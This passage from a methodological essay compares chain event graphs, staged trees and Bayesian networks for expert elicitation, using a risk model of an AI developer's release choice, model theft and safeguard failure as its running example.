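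According to British guidelines that Shenvi cites, 30% of people over 65 and half of those over 80 fall at least once a year. In *Why modelling a complex intervention is an important precursor to trial design*, Eldridge, Spencer and colleagues studied a programme to reduce injuries from falls. They estimated the chance of a fall over 12 months using a probability tree, which is an event tree with probabilities on its branches. *Modelling with non-stratified chain event graphs* (2019) later represented the programme as a chain event graph.

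Health workers assess some people over 65 and classify each as at high or low risk of a fall. They may refer high-risk people to a specialist clinic, and everyone they refer receives treatment. Half of the high-risk people they don't refer and a tenth of the low-risk people also receive treatment. Unassessed people get neither a referral nor treatment.

These rules exclude many combinations. The version in *cegpy* has four variables: where people live and whether they have had an assessment (four values), their risk (two), their referral and treatment (three) and whether they fall (two). That makes 48 combinations, but the tree has only 28 endpoints because it has no referral branch for low-risk people and no treatment step for those without an assessment. In a Bayesian network, these impossible combinations would be zeros in a probability table, as Shenvi shows for the referral variable,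 and would not be visible in the graph.

The graph for this programme has a single position for people whom health workers have assessed as high-risk, whether they live in the community or in an institution such as a care home. From there on, the two groups have the same chances of referral, treatment and falls. Learning that a person has reached this position still changes the probability that they live in an institution, which rises from 4% to 15% in the *cegpy* example.

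The falls case involves a real programme, but Shenvi simulated the data from a staged tree. An algorithm then searched for the stages, so the case doesn't test whether experts can find them. Many of the missing branches come from rules that the programme's designers wrote down. AI experts will rarely have such clear rules, although a developer's published release policy might supply a few.

### Stratified and non-stratified graphs

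The falls graph is *non-stratified*, a class that researchers had largely neglected. Most earlier work dealt with *stratified* graphs, in which every path contains the same kinds of events in the same order. Stratified graphs can represent any Bayesian network whose variables have finitely many values, and they can also show context-specific independence. Non-stratified graphs can also leave out branches and whole events on some paths.

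Shenvi explains the difference between stratified and non-stratified graphs with a virus that has two strains and two possible treatments. Suppose doctors can give either treatment for either strain, and the strain affects recovery only under the second treatment. Every path then runs from strain to treatment to outcome, and a stratified graph is enough. If treatment exists only for the first strain, patients with the second strain go straight from infection to outcome. Only a non-stratified graph can show this without adding a treatment step that those patients don't have.

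The release graph is non-stratified for the same reason. Harm is the third event on the paths where the company publishes the model and the fourth on all the others, so position w7 contains situations at different distances from the start. Smith and Anderson point out that the stages a Bayesian network can express contain only situations at the same distance. The facilitator could make the paths the same length by adding theft and safeguard steps marked "not applicable", but this would give the tree the same artificial values that cluttered the network.

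A non-stratified graph can also put events in a different order on different paths. Shenvi mentions patients who receive treatment before a referral. Some AI developers might likewise give selected customers access to a model before finishing the capability tests. The facilitator could add this as a separate branch, with hosting first and the test results later, without changing the rest of the tree.

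## What each kind of graph can express

The release example seems to suit a chain event graph better than a Bayesian network, but "better" can mean three things, and a graph can do well on one and badly on another. One type of graph may be able to impose a restriction on the probabilities that the other cannot. It may show in the drawing what the other records only in a table. Or it may stay closer to what the expert said, including the order of events and phrases such as "only if".

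A Bayesian network with an arrow between every pair of variables can represent any probability distribution over those variables. Bayesian networks and chain event graphs differ in which probabilities their structure can require to be equal or zero before anyone supplies numbers.

### Every Bayesian network is a staged tree

Varando, Carli and Leonelli (2022), in *Staged Trees and Asymmetry-Labeled DAGs*, give a procedure for converting any Bayesian network whose variables have finitely many values into a staged tree:

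1. Put the variables in an order in which parents come before their children.
2. Draw an event tree that branches on each variable in turn, with a path for every combination of values.
3. Give two situations the same colour if they concern the same variable and its parents have the same values in both.

If every variable in Wilkerson and Smith's hunger network has two values, the corresponding event tree has eight situations just before long-term health. Those situations need only two colours, one for each value of food insecurity, because food insecurity is health's only parent. The coloured tree and the network then allow the same probabilities, because both multiply one factor per variable and require the same factors to be equal.

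Not every staged tree can be converted into a Bayesian network, because leaving out an arrow removes a variable's effect in every situation, not just some. For example, suppose traffic jams affect whether Clara is late only when she drives. Four situations can precede her arrival: train or car, with the roads clear or jammed. There are 15 ways to sort these into groups with equal probabilities of lateness, and a staged tree can express all of them. A Bayesian network can express only four, because it has two arrows to keep or leave out. Clara's pattern, in which the two train situations match and the two car situations differ, is not one of the four, because leaving out the arrow from the roads would make the car situations match as well.

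Staged trees can also equate probabilities that belong to different variables. In Freeman and Smith's invented course, modules A and B are equally hard. If a Bayesian network has one variable for the result in each module, this claim means that entries in two separate probability tables are equal, which leaving out an arrow cannot express. If the variables are instead the order of the modules, the result in the first module taken and the result in the second, the claim means only that there is no arrow from the order to the results. Whether a Bayesian network can express a claim may therefore depend on which variables the modeller chose.

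### Independence that holds only in places

Varando and colleagues describe three relations weaker than conditional independence, each more general than the one before. Their example is a staged tree that software fitted to records of the people aboard the Titanic. The tree branches on class (first, second, third or crew), then sex, survival and age. In the table, X is the variable to predict, Y and Z are earlier variables, and y′ and z′ are alternative values.

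| Relation | Equality | When it holds | Example in the Titanic tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence | P(x \| y, z) = P(x \| y′, z) | For all values of Y and Z | None |
| Context-specific independence | P(x \| y, z) = P(x \| y′, z) | For all values of Y, but only some of Z | Among the crew, sex and survival do not help to predict age |
| Partial independence | P(x \| y, z) = P(x \| y′, z) | For only some values of Y, with Z fixed | First and second class had the same proportion of women, but third class and the crew did not |
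| Local independence | P(x \| y, z) = P(x \| y′, z′) | For particular combinations | Women in third class were as likely to survive as men in first class |

A local equality can look like a coincidence. The equality in the Titanic tree may be only approximate, because the software was balancing accuracy against simplicity.

The release example contains a local equality. If the model is capable, the panel gives the same risk of a serious attack to a stolen internal model, a hosted model whose safeguards have failed and a published model, because attackers can use the model freely in all three situations. The situations differ in the release choice and in theft or safeguard failure, so the equality doesn't imply that any one of those variables is irrelevant.

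Varando and colleagues also show how to convert a staged tree back to a Bayesian network. They draw an arrow from one variable to a later one if changing only the earlier variable's value ever changes the colour of the situation before the later one. The result is the tree's minimal network, which has the fewest arrows of any network that keeps the variables in the same order and allows every set of probabilities the tree allows. It keeps all the tree's conditional independences but loses the weaker relations.

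For Clara, changing the roads makes a difference on car days, and so does changing her means of travel. The minimal network therefore has both arrows, but it doesn't show that the roads make no difference on train days. Even more information is lost in converting the Titanic tree, because its minimal network has an arrow between every pair of variables and so shows no independence.

A facilitator can still use the minimal network to find all of a tree's conditional independences, by applying d-separation to the network instead of comparing colours. But the theorem assumes that every path contains the same variables and that every combination of their values has its own path, and the release tree meets neither condition.

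### The Bayesian network's best defence

A modeller can replace the plain tables in a Bayesian network with small trees, as Boutilier and colleagues did in their 1996 work on context-specific independence. Each tree splits on one parent at a time, and a branch ends as soon as the remaining parents no longer matter.

In the release example, the tree for harm would split first on capability. If the model is not capable, that branch ends with a single probability. If the model is capable, the tree splits on the release choice, then on theft for an internal model or safeguard failure for a hosted one. This takes six entries instead of 24, and nobody has to consider the customer safeguards of an internal model. *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (2011) builds the same idea into the definition of a network by letting a variable's parents depend on the values of other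 variables.

Boutilier and colleagues argue that such trees make it particularly easy to elicit probabilities, because each branch can be read as a rule. By 1996, at least two commercial programs for building networks had special features for entering repeated probabilities. Chickering, Heckerman and Meek (2013), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bayesian Networks with Local Structure*, add that experts often know a good deal about which distributions are equal. If so, someone building a network can use the same judgements that are used to colour a staged tree.

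Chickering and colleagues let the branches of the small tree rejoin, which turns it into a decision graph. A decision graph can make any rows of a variable's table equal, even if the equality follows no pattern. With a decision graph, harm needs only three entries, as in the chain event graph.

Other extensions mark the graph itself. In *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Pensar, Nyman and colleagues (2013) label an arrow with the circumstances in which it has no effect. In an example they borrow, a guard watches workers, visitors and spies approach a building, and notes each person's sex and whether they wear a badge. Female workers wear badges more often than male workers, spies always wear one, and visitors don't have one. An ordinary network has an arrow from sex to badge and needs 11 probabilities. Labelling that arrow "spy, visitor" shows that sex affects badge-wearing only among workers,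 and reduces the number to nine. A Bayesian multinet, which uses different graphs for different circumstances, also needs nine.

Varando and colleagues instead use asymmetry-labelled graphs, which are minimal networks with each arrow coloured by the kind of dependence it represents. The colours show partial and local relations, but a reader needs the staged tree to find out where these relations hold.

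Clara's four situations give a rough measure of how much each device adds.

| Device | Groupings it can show, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Arrows alone | 4 |
| Tree-structured table | 8 |
| Labels on arrows | 12 |
| Decision graph or staged tree | 15 |

A tree-structured table can show Clara's own pattern, but it has to repeat a probability when three situations match. Suppose she is late more often only when she drives on jammed roads. A tree that splits first on how she travelled must then list the ordinary probability twice, once for the train and once for the car on clear roads. Labels on both arrows avoid this repetition. The only groupings they cannot show are the three in which every match is between situations that differ in both travel and roads.

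An extended Bayesian network can therefore impose any equality within a single variable's table that a staged tree can. The remaining objection is that the network's graph may not show these equalities to a reader. Freeman and Smith complain that context-specific networks either hold too much of the model in a non-graphical form or struggle to represent a general class of models efficiently. The first complaint applies to the decision graph for harm, because it is separate from the network, which still has four arrows into that variable.

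Thwaites and Smith (2015), in *A New Method for Tackling Asymmetric Decision Problems*, compare influence diagrams with chain event graphs using a medical example. A doctor chooses one of two treatments, sees whether the patient responds and then decides how to continue. A patient who does not respond will have the worst possible health later, whatever the doctor does next. An influence diagram needs an extra tree, attached to the health variable, to record this. The simplified chain event graph omits the second decision from the paths where the patient does not respond, so readers can easily see that the doctor has only one decision to make there.

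Thwaites and Smith describe these attached trees as close-ups of interesting parts of the chain event graph. This fits the release example, where the decision graph for harm looks much like the half of the chain event graph that deals with capable models. A modeller who already has a network may therefore need only the attached tree, which is less work than building the whole chain event graph.

### Testing the claim about structural asymmetry

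*cegpy*, a paper on chain event graph software, makes a stronger claim. It says that a heavily modified Bayesian network can represent context-specific independence, but that there is "no way to embed structural asymmetries within a BN model". *Beyond Conjugacy for Chain Event Graph Model Selection* (2022) explains that context-specific independence concerns which probabilities are equal, while structural asymmetry concerns which combinations of events are possible.

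The claim is right about labels on arrows. In the guard example, the label shows that sex is irrelevant to whether a visitor wears a badge, but not that visitors have no badges to wear. The story already fixes two of the nine probabilities, at one for spies and zero for visitors. An event tree would include the badge question only for workers, so it would need seven probabilities.

Impossible combinations can hide an independence. In *Contextual Weak Independence in Bayesian Networks*, Wong and Butz (2013) construct a table in which, when Y is 0, X can be 0 or 1 only if Z and W are also 0 or 1. Within that range, Z and W do not help to predict X, but over their full range they do, because they determine which values of X are possible. Wong and Butz show that neither a multinet nor a network with the kind of auxiliary variables that Boutilier and colleagues propose represents this independence.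 In a staged tree, the four situations in which Z and W are 0 or 1 would share a colour.

But other extensions do handle structural asymmetry. Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2012), in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, use contingent Bayesian networks, which other researchers had defined by 2005. Their example is an aircraft on a radar screen. If it is a helicopter, it has a rotor of some length, which affects whether the radar signal shows a characteristic flash. If it is a fixed-wing plane, rotor length has no value. Each variable comes with a decision tree that determines which other variables it depends on, and a scenario needs to include only the variables that those trees call for. Its probability is the product of the factors for the included variables:

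P(scenario) = product of P(x | the values that x's tree uses), over the variables x in the scenario

In the release example, the contingent network would have three factors for a published model, covering capability, release and harm. It would have a fourth factor for theft if the model is internal, or for safeguard failure if the model is hosted. It would therefore have the same 20 scenarios as the event tree.

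Researchers on decision problems had also worked on structural asymmetry before chain event graphs existed, though they use the term in a narrower sense. *A symbolic algebra for the computation of expected utilities* (2016) calls an asymmetry structural if the past determines whether a variable occurs, and functional if it determines only which outcomes or options are available. Nielsen and Jensen, whose paper first appeared in 2000, label a variable with the condition under which it occurs. If the condition is not met, the variable and everything downstream of it drop out of the scenario.

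That rule causes a problem when two mutually exclusive variables affect the same outcome. In Nielsen and Jensen's example, Joe may take a woman to a restaurant, where he chooses the menu, or to the cinema, where he chooses the film. Both choices affect his satisfaction with the evening. Because one of them is always missing, the rule would always remove his satisfaction too. Nielsen and Jensen avoid this by adding a "no decision" value to both choices.

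The release example has the same structure, because theft and safeguard failure both lead to harm but never arise together. Under Nielsen and Jensen's rule, harm would drop out of every scenario unless the modeller added a "not applicable" value or drew harm more than once. Their method is a counterexample to the claim that no graphical method handled structural asymmetry before chain event graphs, but it would suit this example badly.

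*Decision analysis networks* (Díez, Luque and colleagues) proposes another compact graph for such problems. This graph can rule out combinations of values and leave the order of decisions partly open. The version by Bermejo, Díez Vegas and Luque Gallego (2018) also covers information that becomes available only in some circumstances.

The claim in *cegpy* therefore holds for ordinary Bayesian networks and for labels that show only independence, but it is too strong if it covers every extension. Thwaites and colleagues wrote more carefully that a Bayesian network could in theory handle such problems, but with tables full of zeros and repeated probabilities. Contingent networks avoid those tables by attaching a decision tree to each variable. The reader then has to look beyond the arrows to learn which events can occur, whereas a chain event graph shows all of this in one drawing.

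### Repairing the release network

The release network's main problem is that it has no variable for whether attackers can use the model freely, and none of these extensions adds one.

Suppose the analyst adds the variable "attackers have unrestricted access" (A) between release and harm. Its parents are release choice, theft and safeguard failure, and they determine its value completely:

- If the company published the model, the answer is yes.
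- If the company kept it internal, the answer is yes only if someone stole it.
- If the company hosted it, the answer is yes only if the safeguards failed.

Harm now has two parents, capability and access. The repaired network has six variables and eight arrows, one more of each than before, but the table for harm shrinks from 24 rows to four. The table for access needs no judgements from the experts, because its entries follow logically from the definition of access.

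The rest of the network is unchanged. Capability needs one probability and release choice needs four. Theft and safeguard failure need one each, if the analyst sets their probabilities to zero where they do not arise. With the four for harm, the total is 11 free probabilities, down from 35 in the original network. A tree-structured table for harm removes one more, because access makes no difference if the model is not capable. This leaves 10, the same number as in the chain event graph.

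| Model | Probabilities for harm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, possible combinations only | 10 | 17 |
| Original network, tree-structured harm table | 6 | 13 |
| Original network, decision graph for harm | 3 | 10 |
| Repaired network, ordinary harm table | 4 | 11 |
| Repaired network, tree-structured harm table | 3 | 10 |
| Chain event graph | 3 | 10 |

The models in the last two rows allow the same 20 scenarios and require the same probabilities to be equal, so any set of answers from the experts would give the same results in either. The original network with a decision graph for harm is also equivalent to them. The chain event graph therefore has no advantage over a well-built Bayesian network in this example, on the first meaning of "better".

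Adding access to the network also turns the equal risks of stolen, jailbroken and published models from a local equality among the original variables into an ordinary conditional independence. Harm is independent of the route, given capability and access. The graph shows this by having no arrows from release choice, theft or safeguard failure to harm, and a facilitator can check it with the usual questions.

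Boutilier and colleagues provide a precedent for adding a variable like this. Suppose that a two-valued variable depends on B₁ and B₂ if a switch is on, and on B₃ and B₄ if it is off. An ordinary table needs 32 rows. They replace it with two auxiliary variables, one for each position of the switch, which need four rows each, and a final variable that copies whichever of the two applies. Access is similar, with the release choice as the switch. But their auxiliary variables describe what would happen if the switch were on or off, whereas attackers either have access to a model or they don't, so an expert can discuss access without knowing why the analyst added it.

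They also warn that the arrows of such a network don't show the context-specific independences. In the release example, three arrows lead into access, and a reader has to check the table for access to learn that theft matters only for internal models. The two models therefore still differ in what a reader can see.

| What the experts said | Repaired network | Chain event graph |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves try just as hard whether or not the model is capable | No arrow from capability to theft | The two theft positions share a colour |
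| Once attackers have free use of a capable model, the route does not matter | No arrows to harm from release, theft or safeguard failure | Three routes meet at one position |
| If the model is not capable, nothing the company did matters | Inside the harm table | Every path for such a model reaches one position before harm |
| Theft matters only if the model is internal | Zeros in the theft table | Only internal paths include theft |
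| Safeguards matter only if the model is hosted | Zeros in the safeguard table | Only hosted paths include safeguard failure |

The Bayesian network shows the first two claims at least as clearly as the chain event graph, with about half as many nodes. The chain event graph shows the other three more clearly. It is also better suited to events whose order varies, because an ordinary Bayesian network can have an arrow between two events in only one direction.

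Both models can accommodate the panel's later objections. If an expert says that a stolen copy is worse than access through a hosted service, the facilitator can split a position in the chain event graph or give the access variable in the Bayesian network a third value. With a tree-structured harm table, either change requires one extra probability.

Much of the chain event graph's apparent advantage over the first network thus came from a variable that the first network lacked. The event tree helped to reveal it, because the experts sorted the harm situations into piles and the facilitator then had to ask what the situations in each pile had in common. A list of variables does not prompt that question, since it contains only variables somebody has already thought of. In Smith and Anderson's story of the explorer and the snake, the merged position revealed a variable, danger from a bite,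 in the same way as the piles did.

However, a careful listener could have found the access variable without a tree, because the expert nearly named it. This account is invented and was written to be clear. Real experts may describe three routes to the same danger without pointing out that the danger is the same, and a tree would probably help more in those cases.

A team can also use the tree to find the variables and then draw the network. Bearfield and Marsh studied train derailments in *Generalising Event Trees Using Bayesian Networks* (2005) and recommend using the two notations together. They show that redrawing an event tree as a Bayesian network makes it clearer which events affect later ones. An analyst must understand this to build the tree correctly. In the release example, the tree also helps with drawing the network, because its merged branches reveal a variable that makes the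 network simpler.

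## Costs, evidence and how to choose between the graphs

The release tree has 17 situations and fits on one page. Most of the effort in building a chain event graph goes into the tree behind it, which a team has to draw, order and colour before merging anything.

### How fast trees grow

Suppose a process has n events, each with two outcomes, and every event arises on every path. The tree then has one situation for the first event, two for the second, four for the third and so on:

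1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

An event tree of ten binary events has 1,023 situations, whereas a Bayesian network of the same events has ten nodes. Merging situations that share a position may not reduce this number much, because in long sequences few situations share one unless the dependence between events is simple (Strong, 2023, *Methodological Advances in Explainable Modelling using Chain Event Graphs*).

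Colouring the tree becomes impractical before drawing it does. The last of the ten events has 512 situations, which form 130,816 pairs. The panel in the release example could sort ten cards into piles by risk, but nobody could reliably sort 512. For a Bayesian network, the experts only need to name the event's parents, and three two-valued parents give eight rows in its probability table.

Trees grow far more slowly when paths end early. For example, if an attack has several steps that must all succeed, each path stops at the first failure.

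| Two-valued events | Situations if every path includes every event | Situations if the first failure ends the path |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 |

The number of events alone is therefore a poor guide, so a team should sketch the tree and count its situations before rejecting it as too large.

An analyst can also draw only the part of a tree that concerns one event. Varando and colleagues studied a survey of 8,938 Italian firms with 15 variables, for which the full tree would have more than 100,000 endpoints. They first learned a Bayesian network from the data, in which only two variables had arrows into revenue growth: the firm's size and whether it had made innovations other than new products or services. They then drew a small tree of those two variables and growth. Its colours show that these innovations made no difference to the chance of growth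 for large firms, but did for small and medium-sized ones.

### Disputes about order

Ten events can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. A story usually suggests one order, but experts may tell the story differently. One may say that a company tests its model and then decides how to release it, while another may say that the company settles on a release plan first and the tests come too late to change it.

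These experts seem to disagree about timing, but they also disagree about whether one event affects the other. The facilitator can ask, "If the tests had gone differently, would the company have released the model differently?" If the panel agrees that the answer is no, the order of the two events doesn't affect any probability, and the facilitator can use whichever order gives the clearer tree. If the answer is yes, the tests belong first. The experts may also say that each event can affect the other, because bad results delay a release and a fixed release date cuts testing short. In that case the tree needs more than one event for testing.

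The order of the variables matters less in a Bayesian network than in a tree. In the release network, the arrow between capability and release choice could point either way without changing which probability distributions the network can represent. A facilitator who reverses that order in the tree has to redraw its first two levels.

The order of branching also determines which patterns the colours can show. A tree for Clara's journey that branches on travel, then roads, then lateness can use a shared colour to show that the roads don't affect whether she is late on train days. No shared colour would show this if the tree branched on roads, then lateness, then travel.

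### Shared causes

AI risk models are likely to contain factors that affect many events, such as the general level of AI capability, the attackers' competence or the developer's care. A Bayesian network represents such a factor with one node and an arrow to each event it affects. A tree has to split on the factor before the first event it affects, and everything after the split appears twice.

Suppose the panel decides that attackers' competence affects theft, safeguard failure and the risk of a serious attack, with or without the new model. The repaired release network grows from six variables to seven. If the tree branches on competence first, the chain event graph grows from ten positions to 21. With three such factors, the network has nine variables and the chain event graph has 87 positions.

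Colours keep the number of probabilities down because copies of an event can share a stage wherever the factor makes no difference. But readers then have to notice that nodes in distant parts of the graph have the same colour. For AI risk, this is probably a more serious problem than the number of events, since many attack pathways end early but most have shared causes.

### Claims of exact equality

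An expert may fairly object to stages because no two real situations have exactly the same probabilities, but this objection applies equally to Bayesian networks. In the release example, leaving out the arrow from capability to theft means treating the probabilities in the two theft situations as exactly equal, just as giving those situations the same colour does.

With either graph, before giving two probabilities the same value, the facilitator should ask whether the true probabilities could differ by enough to change the decision. If they are 20% and 22%, using 21% for both will rarely matter.

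### Attackers and defenders who respond to each other

An ordinary Bayesian network cannot contain feedback loops, and an ordinary event tree is finite, so both can represent a fixed number of rounds between attackers and defenders but not an open-ended contest.

A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the same variables for each period and adds arrows from one period to the next. For example, this month's safeguards affect this month's attacks, which affect next month's safeguards. With two variables a month, a year takes 24 nodes. If each variable has two possible values, an event tree covering the same year would have more than 16 million endpoints.

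Strong describes two dynamic versions of the chain event graph. The first starts from an infinite tree, for processes that can recur indefinitely. Situations with the same future merge as usual, so the graph can loop back on itself. Suppose that each time attackers find a trick for getting past the safeguards, the developer repairs the weakness in time with probability 0.9, and a serious attack comes first with probability 0.1. After a repair, the process returns to the position where attackers are looking for a new trick. A graph with very few positions can describe any number of rounds, and the probability of an attack within five tricks is

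1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The loop is valid only if each new trick is as dangerous as the last. If developers learn from each repair, the situations before and after it have different futures, so they do not merge and a longer graph must replace the loop.

The branches can also carry holding times, which describe how much time passes before the next event. In *Beyond Conjugacy for Chain Event Graph Model Selection*, two situations with holding times share a stage only if both their probabilities and their holding times follow the same pattern. Modelling these times could help a regulator who wants to know whether developers repair a weakness within days or months.

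The second dynamic version keeps a finite tree but lets its probabilities and colours change between periods. It would suit a regulator who reviews the release tree for each new generation of AI models.

A dynamic Bayesian network is the simpler choice if the same few quantities change in every round. A dynamic chain event graph fits better if the outcome of one round determines which events can happen in the next. With either graph, the experts have to estimate how quickly each side learns, which is difficult without a record of past rounds.

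### Software

Bayesian networks have a clear advantage in software. *cegpy* lists several well-maintained programs for them, including Netica, GeNIe, Hugin and BARD. BARD supports groups of experts building a network together. *stCEG* (Calley and Williamson, 2025) compares the four packages for chain event graphs, including its own.

| Package | Language | Impossible branches | User can choose all colours | User can set all starting probabilities | Point-and-click interface |
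|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ceg | R | No | No | No | No |
| stagedtrees | R | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| cegpy | Python | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| stCEG | R | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

stCEG comes closest to what a facilitator needs. A user can colour the situations that the experts feel sure about and leave an algorithm to colour the rest from data. However, it still needs a dataset to build the tree. It draws a branch for every combination of the chosen variables, and the user then deletes the impossible ones.

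cegpy draws only the paths that appear in its data, so an attack that has never happened would be missing until someone added it. In 2022 its developers wrote that letting users enter a tree directly would be extremely useful for elicitation, but the package could not yet do it.

A facilitator could avoid this problem by making up a table with one row for each scenario, 20 in the release example. But if the package then updated the experts' probabilities, it would count those rows as real cases. For a graph this small, paper and a spreadsheet are enough, since the calculations only multiply probabilities along paths and add up the results.

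### How well each graph fits data

Most comparisons of the two graphs use data rather than experts' accounts. They usually score each model by the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −2 log L + k log N

Here L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data, k is the number of free probabilities in the model and N is the number of cases. Lower scores are better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second penalizes complexity.

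The first three comparisons in the table come from Varando and colleagues, and the fourth comes from *Using Staged Tree Models for Health Data* (Filigheddu, Leonelli and colleagues, 2023).

| Data | Cases | Variables | BIC, Bayesian network | BIC, staged tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People aboard the Titanic | 2,201 | 4 | 10,502.28 | 10,440.39 |
| Survey of daily life in Italy | 38,156 | 5 | 251,781 | 251,648 |
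| Survey of Italian firms | 8,938 | 15 | 134,311 | 133,689 |
| Patients with fungal lung infections | 131 | 12 | 1,758.46 | 1,706.43 |

The staged tree scores better in every comparison. On the Titanic data, this is mostly because it has fewer free probabilities than the network, 16 rather than 23. With 2,201 cases, each free probability adds about 7.7 to the BIC, so having seven fewer accounts for 54 points of the tree's 62-point advantage. Closer fit accounts for the other eight.

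Some of the comparisons also favour the tree by design. Varando and colleagues learned a network from each of nine datasets, converted it to a staged tree and used an algorithm to merge stages whenever this improved the BIC. The tree scored better on all nine, but it could not have scored worse because it started with the network's score. The tree for the Italian firms has the same advantage. All the networks used ordinary probability tables, without the extensions that let a network express the same equalities as a tree.

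A second search on the nine datasets is more informative about elicitation because it added only context-specific independences, which experts can put into words, as in "only if she drove". On four datasets, this search kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. On the other five it kept less than a third, including none on the breast cancer data. Much of the improvement on those five therefore came from equalities with no simple pattern, which an algorithm can find but an expert would struggle to state.

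In the fungal infection study, the network implied that once doctors knew whether a patient had entered intensive care, nothing else helped to predict death. The staged tree indicated that time to diagnosis also mattered, but only for patients who had not entered intensive care. A doctor could confirm or reject an asymmetry like this. However, the researchers kept only the network arrows that appeared in more than half of 5,000 resampled searches, which may not produce the network with the best BIC. They also judged the dataset too small to test predictions.

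*Refining a Bayesian Network Using a Chain Event Graph* (Barclay, Hutton and Smith, 2013) also compares the two graphs, using data on 890 children born in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 1977. The data cover social background, economic situation, admission to hospital and stressful events in the family. Strong reports that the chain event graph outperformed the Bayesian network on these data.

Strong then improved on the earlier chain event graph by splitting the tree's three-way branching point for the number of stressful events (low, average or high) into two. The first separates high from not high, and the second divides the families that were not high into average and low. The new graph scored better and sorted the families into three groups, with roughly 12%, 22% and 46% chances of a high number of events. The best graph therefore depends partly on how someone divides the outcomes, which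 facilitators also have to decide.

Models with better BIC scores don't always give more accurate answers. *Staged Event Trees for Transparent Treatment Effect Estimation* (Varando, Leonelli and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on simulated data with a known treatment effect. Some datasets came from random staged trees and others from networks, with 100 to 10,000 cases each. Methods based on Bayesian networks estimated the effect about as accurately as those based on staged trees. This result is more relevant than a BIC score to a regulator who wants to know how much a safeguard reduces risk, because that is a similar question. However, the simulated datasets were large by the standards of AI risk.

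*Estimating Staged Event Tree Models via Hierarchical Clustering on the Simplex* (Shoaib, Riccomagno and colleagues, 2026) tests faster ways to find stages, though it does not compare staged trees with Bayesian networks. On 4,800 simulated datasets with five to 11 variables, the usual search slowed to tens of seconds at 11 variables, while the best of the paper's faster methods took almost no time and gave similar results. These methods make it easier to colour larger trees by computer, but they do not help experts check them.

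### Why good fit does not show good elicitation

In all of these studies, data determined which situations shared a colour. The Titanic's records show how often women in third class and men in first class survived, so an algorithm can test whether the two rates are close enough to merge. Nobody has comparable records of stolen AI models, so a panel would have to choose the colours from its own beliefs, with no data to check them against. The flexibility that lets an algorithm describe 38,156 survey answers compactly would also give the panel more equalities to get wrong.

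Even when the colours are learned from data, a detailed pattern may be partly noise. *Beyond Conjugacy for Chain Event Graph Model Selection* reports simulations in which 450 situations belonged to two stages. The standard algorithm found between 10 and 11 stages on average, while a newer method found about two.

The evidence on how well people understand each kind of graph is much weaker. Filigheddu and colleagues write that staged trees helped clinicians understand the risk factors more intuitively than Bayesian networks did. They worked closely with those clinicians, so the remark deserves some weight, but they did not measure the clinicians' understanding.

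None of these studies had similar groups of experts model the same problem with different graphs. A fair test could use a process with records that the experts have not seen, such as a hospital's referrals or past break-ins at a company. One group would build a chain event graph and another would build a Bayesian network with tree-structured tables, with equally experienced facilitators for both. The researchers could then compare how many pathways each group missed, how long the work took and how well each model predicted the records.

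Until someone runs such a test, the case for using trees with experts rests on worked examples and the reasonable expectation that people can check a claim more easily when they can see it.

### A tree for the pathway and a network for the background

A team doesn't have to use one graph for everything. It can draw the pathway as an event tree and put the shared causes in a Bayesian network:

1. The experts describe the pathway, and the facilitator draws it as a tree without background factors.
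2. At each branching point, the facilitator asks, "What else about the world would make this more or less likely?"
3. Factors that come up at several points go into a Bayesian network, and the experts say which of them depend on one another.
4. The experts give the tree's probabilities separately for each combination of the factors that matter at that point.
5. The analyst calculates the probability of each ending for every combination of factors, and only then averages over the combinations.

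If b stands for a combination of background factors, the last step is

P(ending) = sum over all b of P(b) × P(ending | b)

The averaging has to come last, because averaging each step first treats the steps as independent even though the team has identified their common cause. In the earlier example of a four-step harm, that mistake lowered the probability from 0.328 to 0.0625.

With three background factors, the experts in the release example could still look at a tree with 17 situations instead of a graph with 87 positions. But the hybrid doesn't by itself reduce the number of probabilities. If all three factors affected every branch, each probability would need eight versions. The facilitator should therefore ask which factors matter at each point, as when choosing parents in a Bayesian network. The analyst can then convert the pathway into network variables and run the whole model in ordinary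 Bayesian network software.

This arrangement assumes that the background influences the pathway but not the reverse. If a theft leads the developer to improve its security, the team needs to add a separate event for that response to the tree. If this cycle of theft and response repeats many times, the team needs a dynamic model.

### Choosing a graph

A team can choose between the graphs after the first interviews, when it has a draft list of events but has not yet asked for any probabilities.

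1. **Start with the question.** If the decision-maker wants to know which route leads to harm and where to block it, a tree is the natural starting point. A Bayesian network suits questions about how several conditions combine, or what a new piece of evidence implies about them.
2. **Compare possible scenarios with combinations.** The release example has 20 possible scenarios out of 48 combinations, which favours a tree. If nearly every combination can occur, the tree loses its main advantage.
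3. **Ask each expert for the order of events.** Disagreements that reflect different beliefs about influence need discussion whichever graph the team uses. If the conditions simply exist side by side, a Bayesian network avoids an artificial order.
4. **List the shared causes.** A tree can usually accommodate one by branching on it first. Two or more favour a Bayesian network or the hybrid.
5. **Count the situations.** The staged tree for the survey of daily life in Italy had 45, and Varando and colleagues described it as already "rather extensive". Much beyond that size, a team should use coarser events, split the tree or change to another graph.

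No formula combines the answers, but some patterns lead to a fairly clear choice.

| What the team finds | Suitable graph |
|---|---|
| Many impossible combinations, an agreed order, at most one shared cause and a tree that fits on a page | Chain event graph |
| Few impossible combinations, no natural order or many interacting conditions | Bayesian network |
| A clear pathway with impossible branches, and several shared causes | Hybrid |
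| Repeated responses between attackers and defenders that matter to the decision | Dynamic version of either graph |

The first row describes the release example, where capability is the only shared cause and already comes first. Filigheddu and colleagues give similar reasons for using a staged tree to model their patients' progress through hospital. The tree had five variables in a clear order, and patients who did not enter intensive care could not be intubated.

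The Berkeley team's phishing example belongs in the second row, because its variables can take almost any combination of values and none has to come first. A model that followed a phishing attack from the first message to the failure of a power grid would belong in the third row, because the steps would happen in a definite order and the attack could end early at many points. The attackers' skill and the AI system's capability would also affect most of the steps.

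## Handling disagreement and testing the structure

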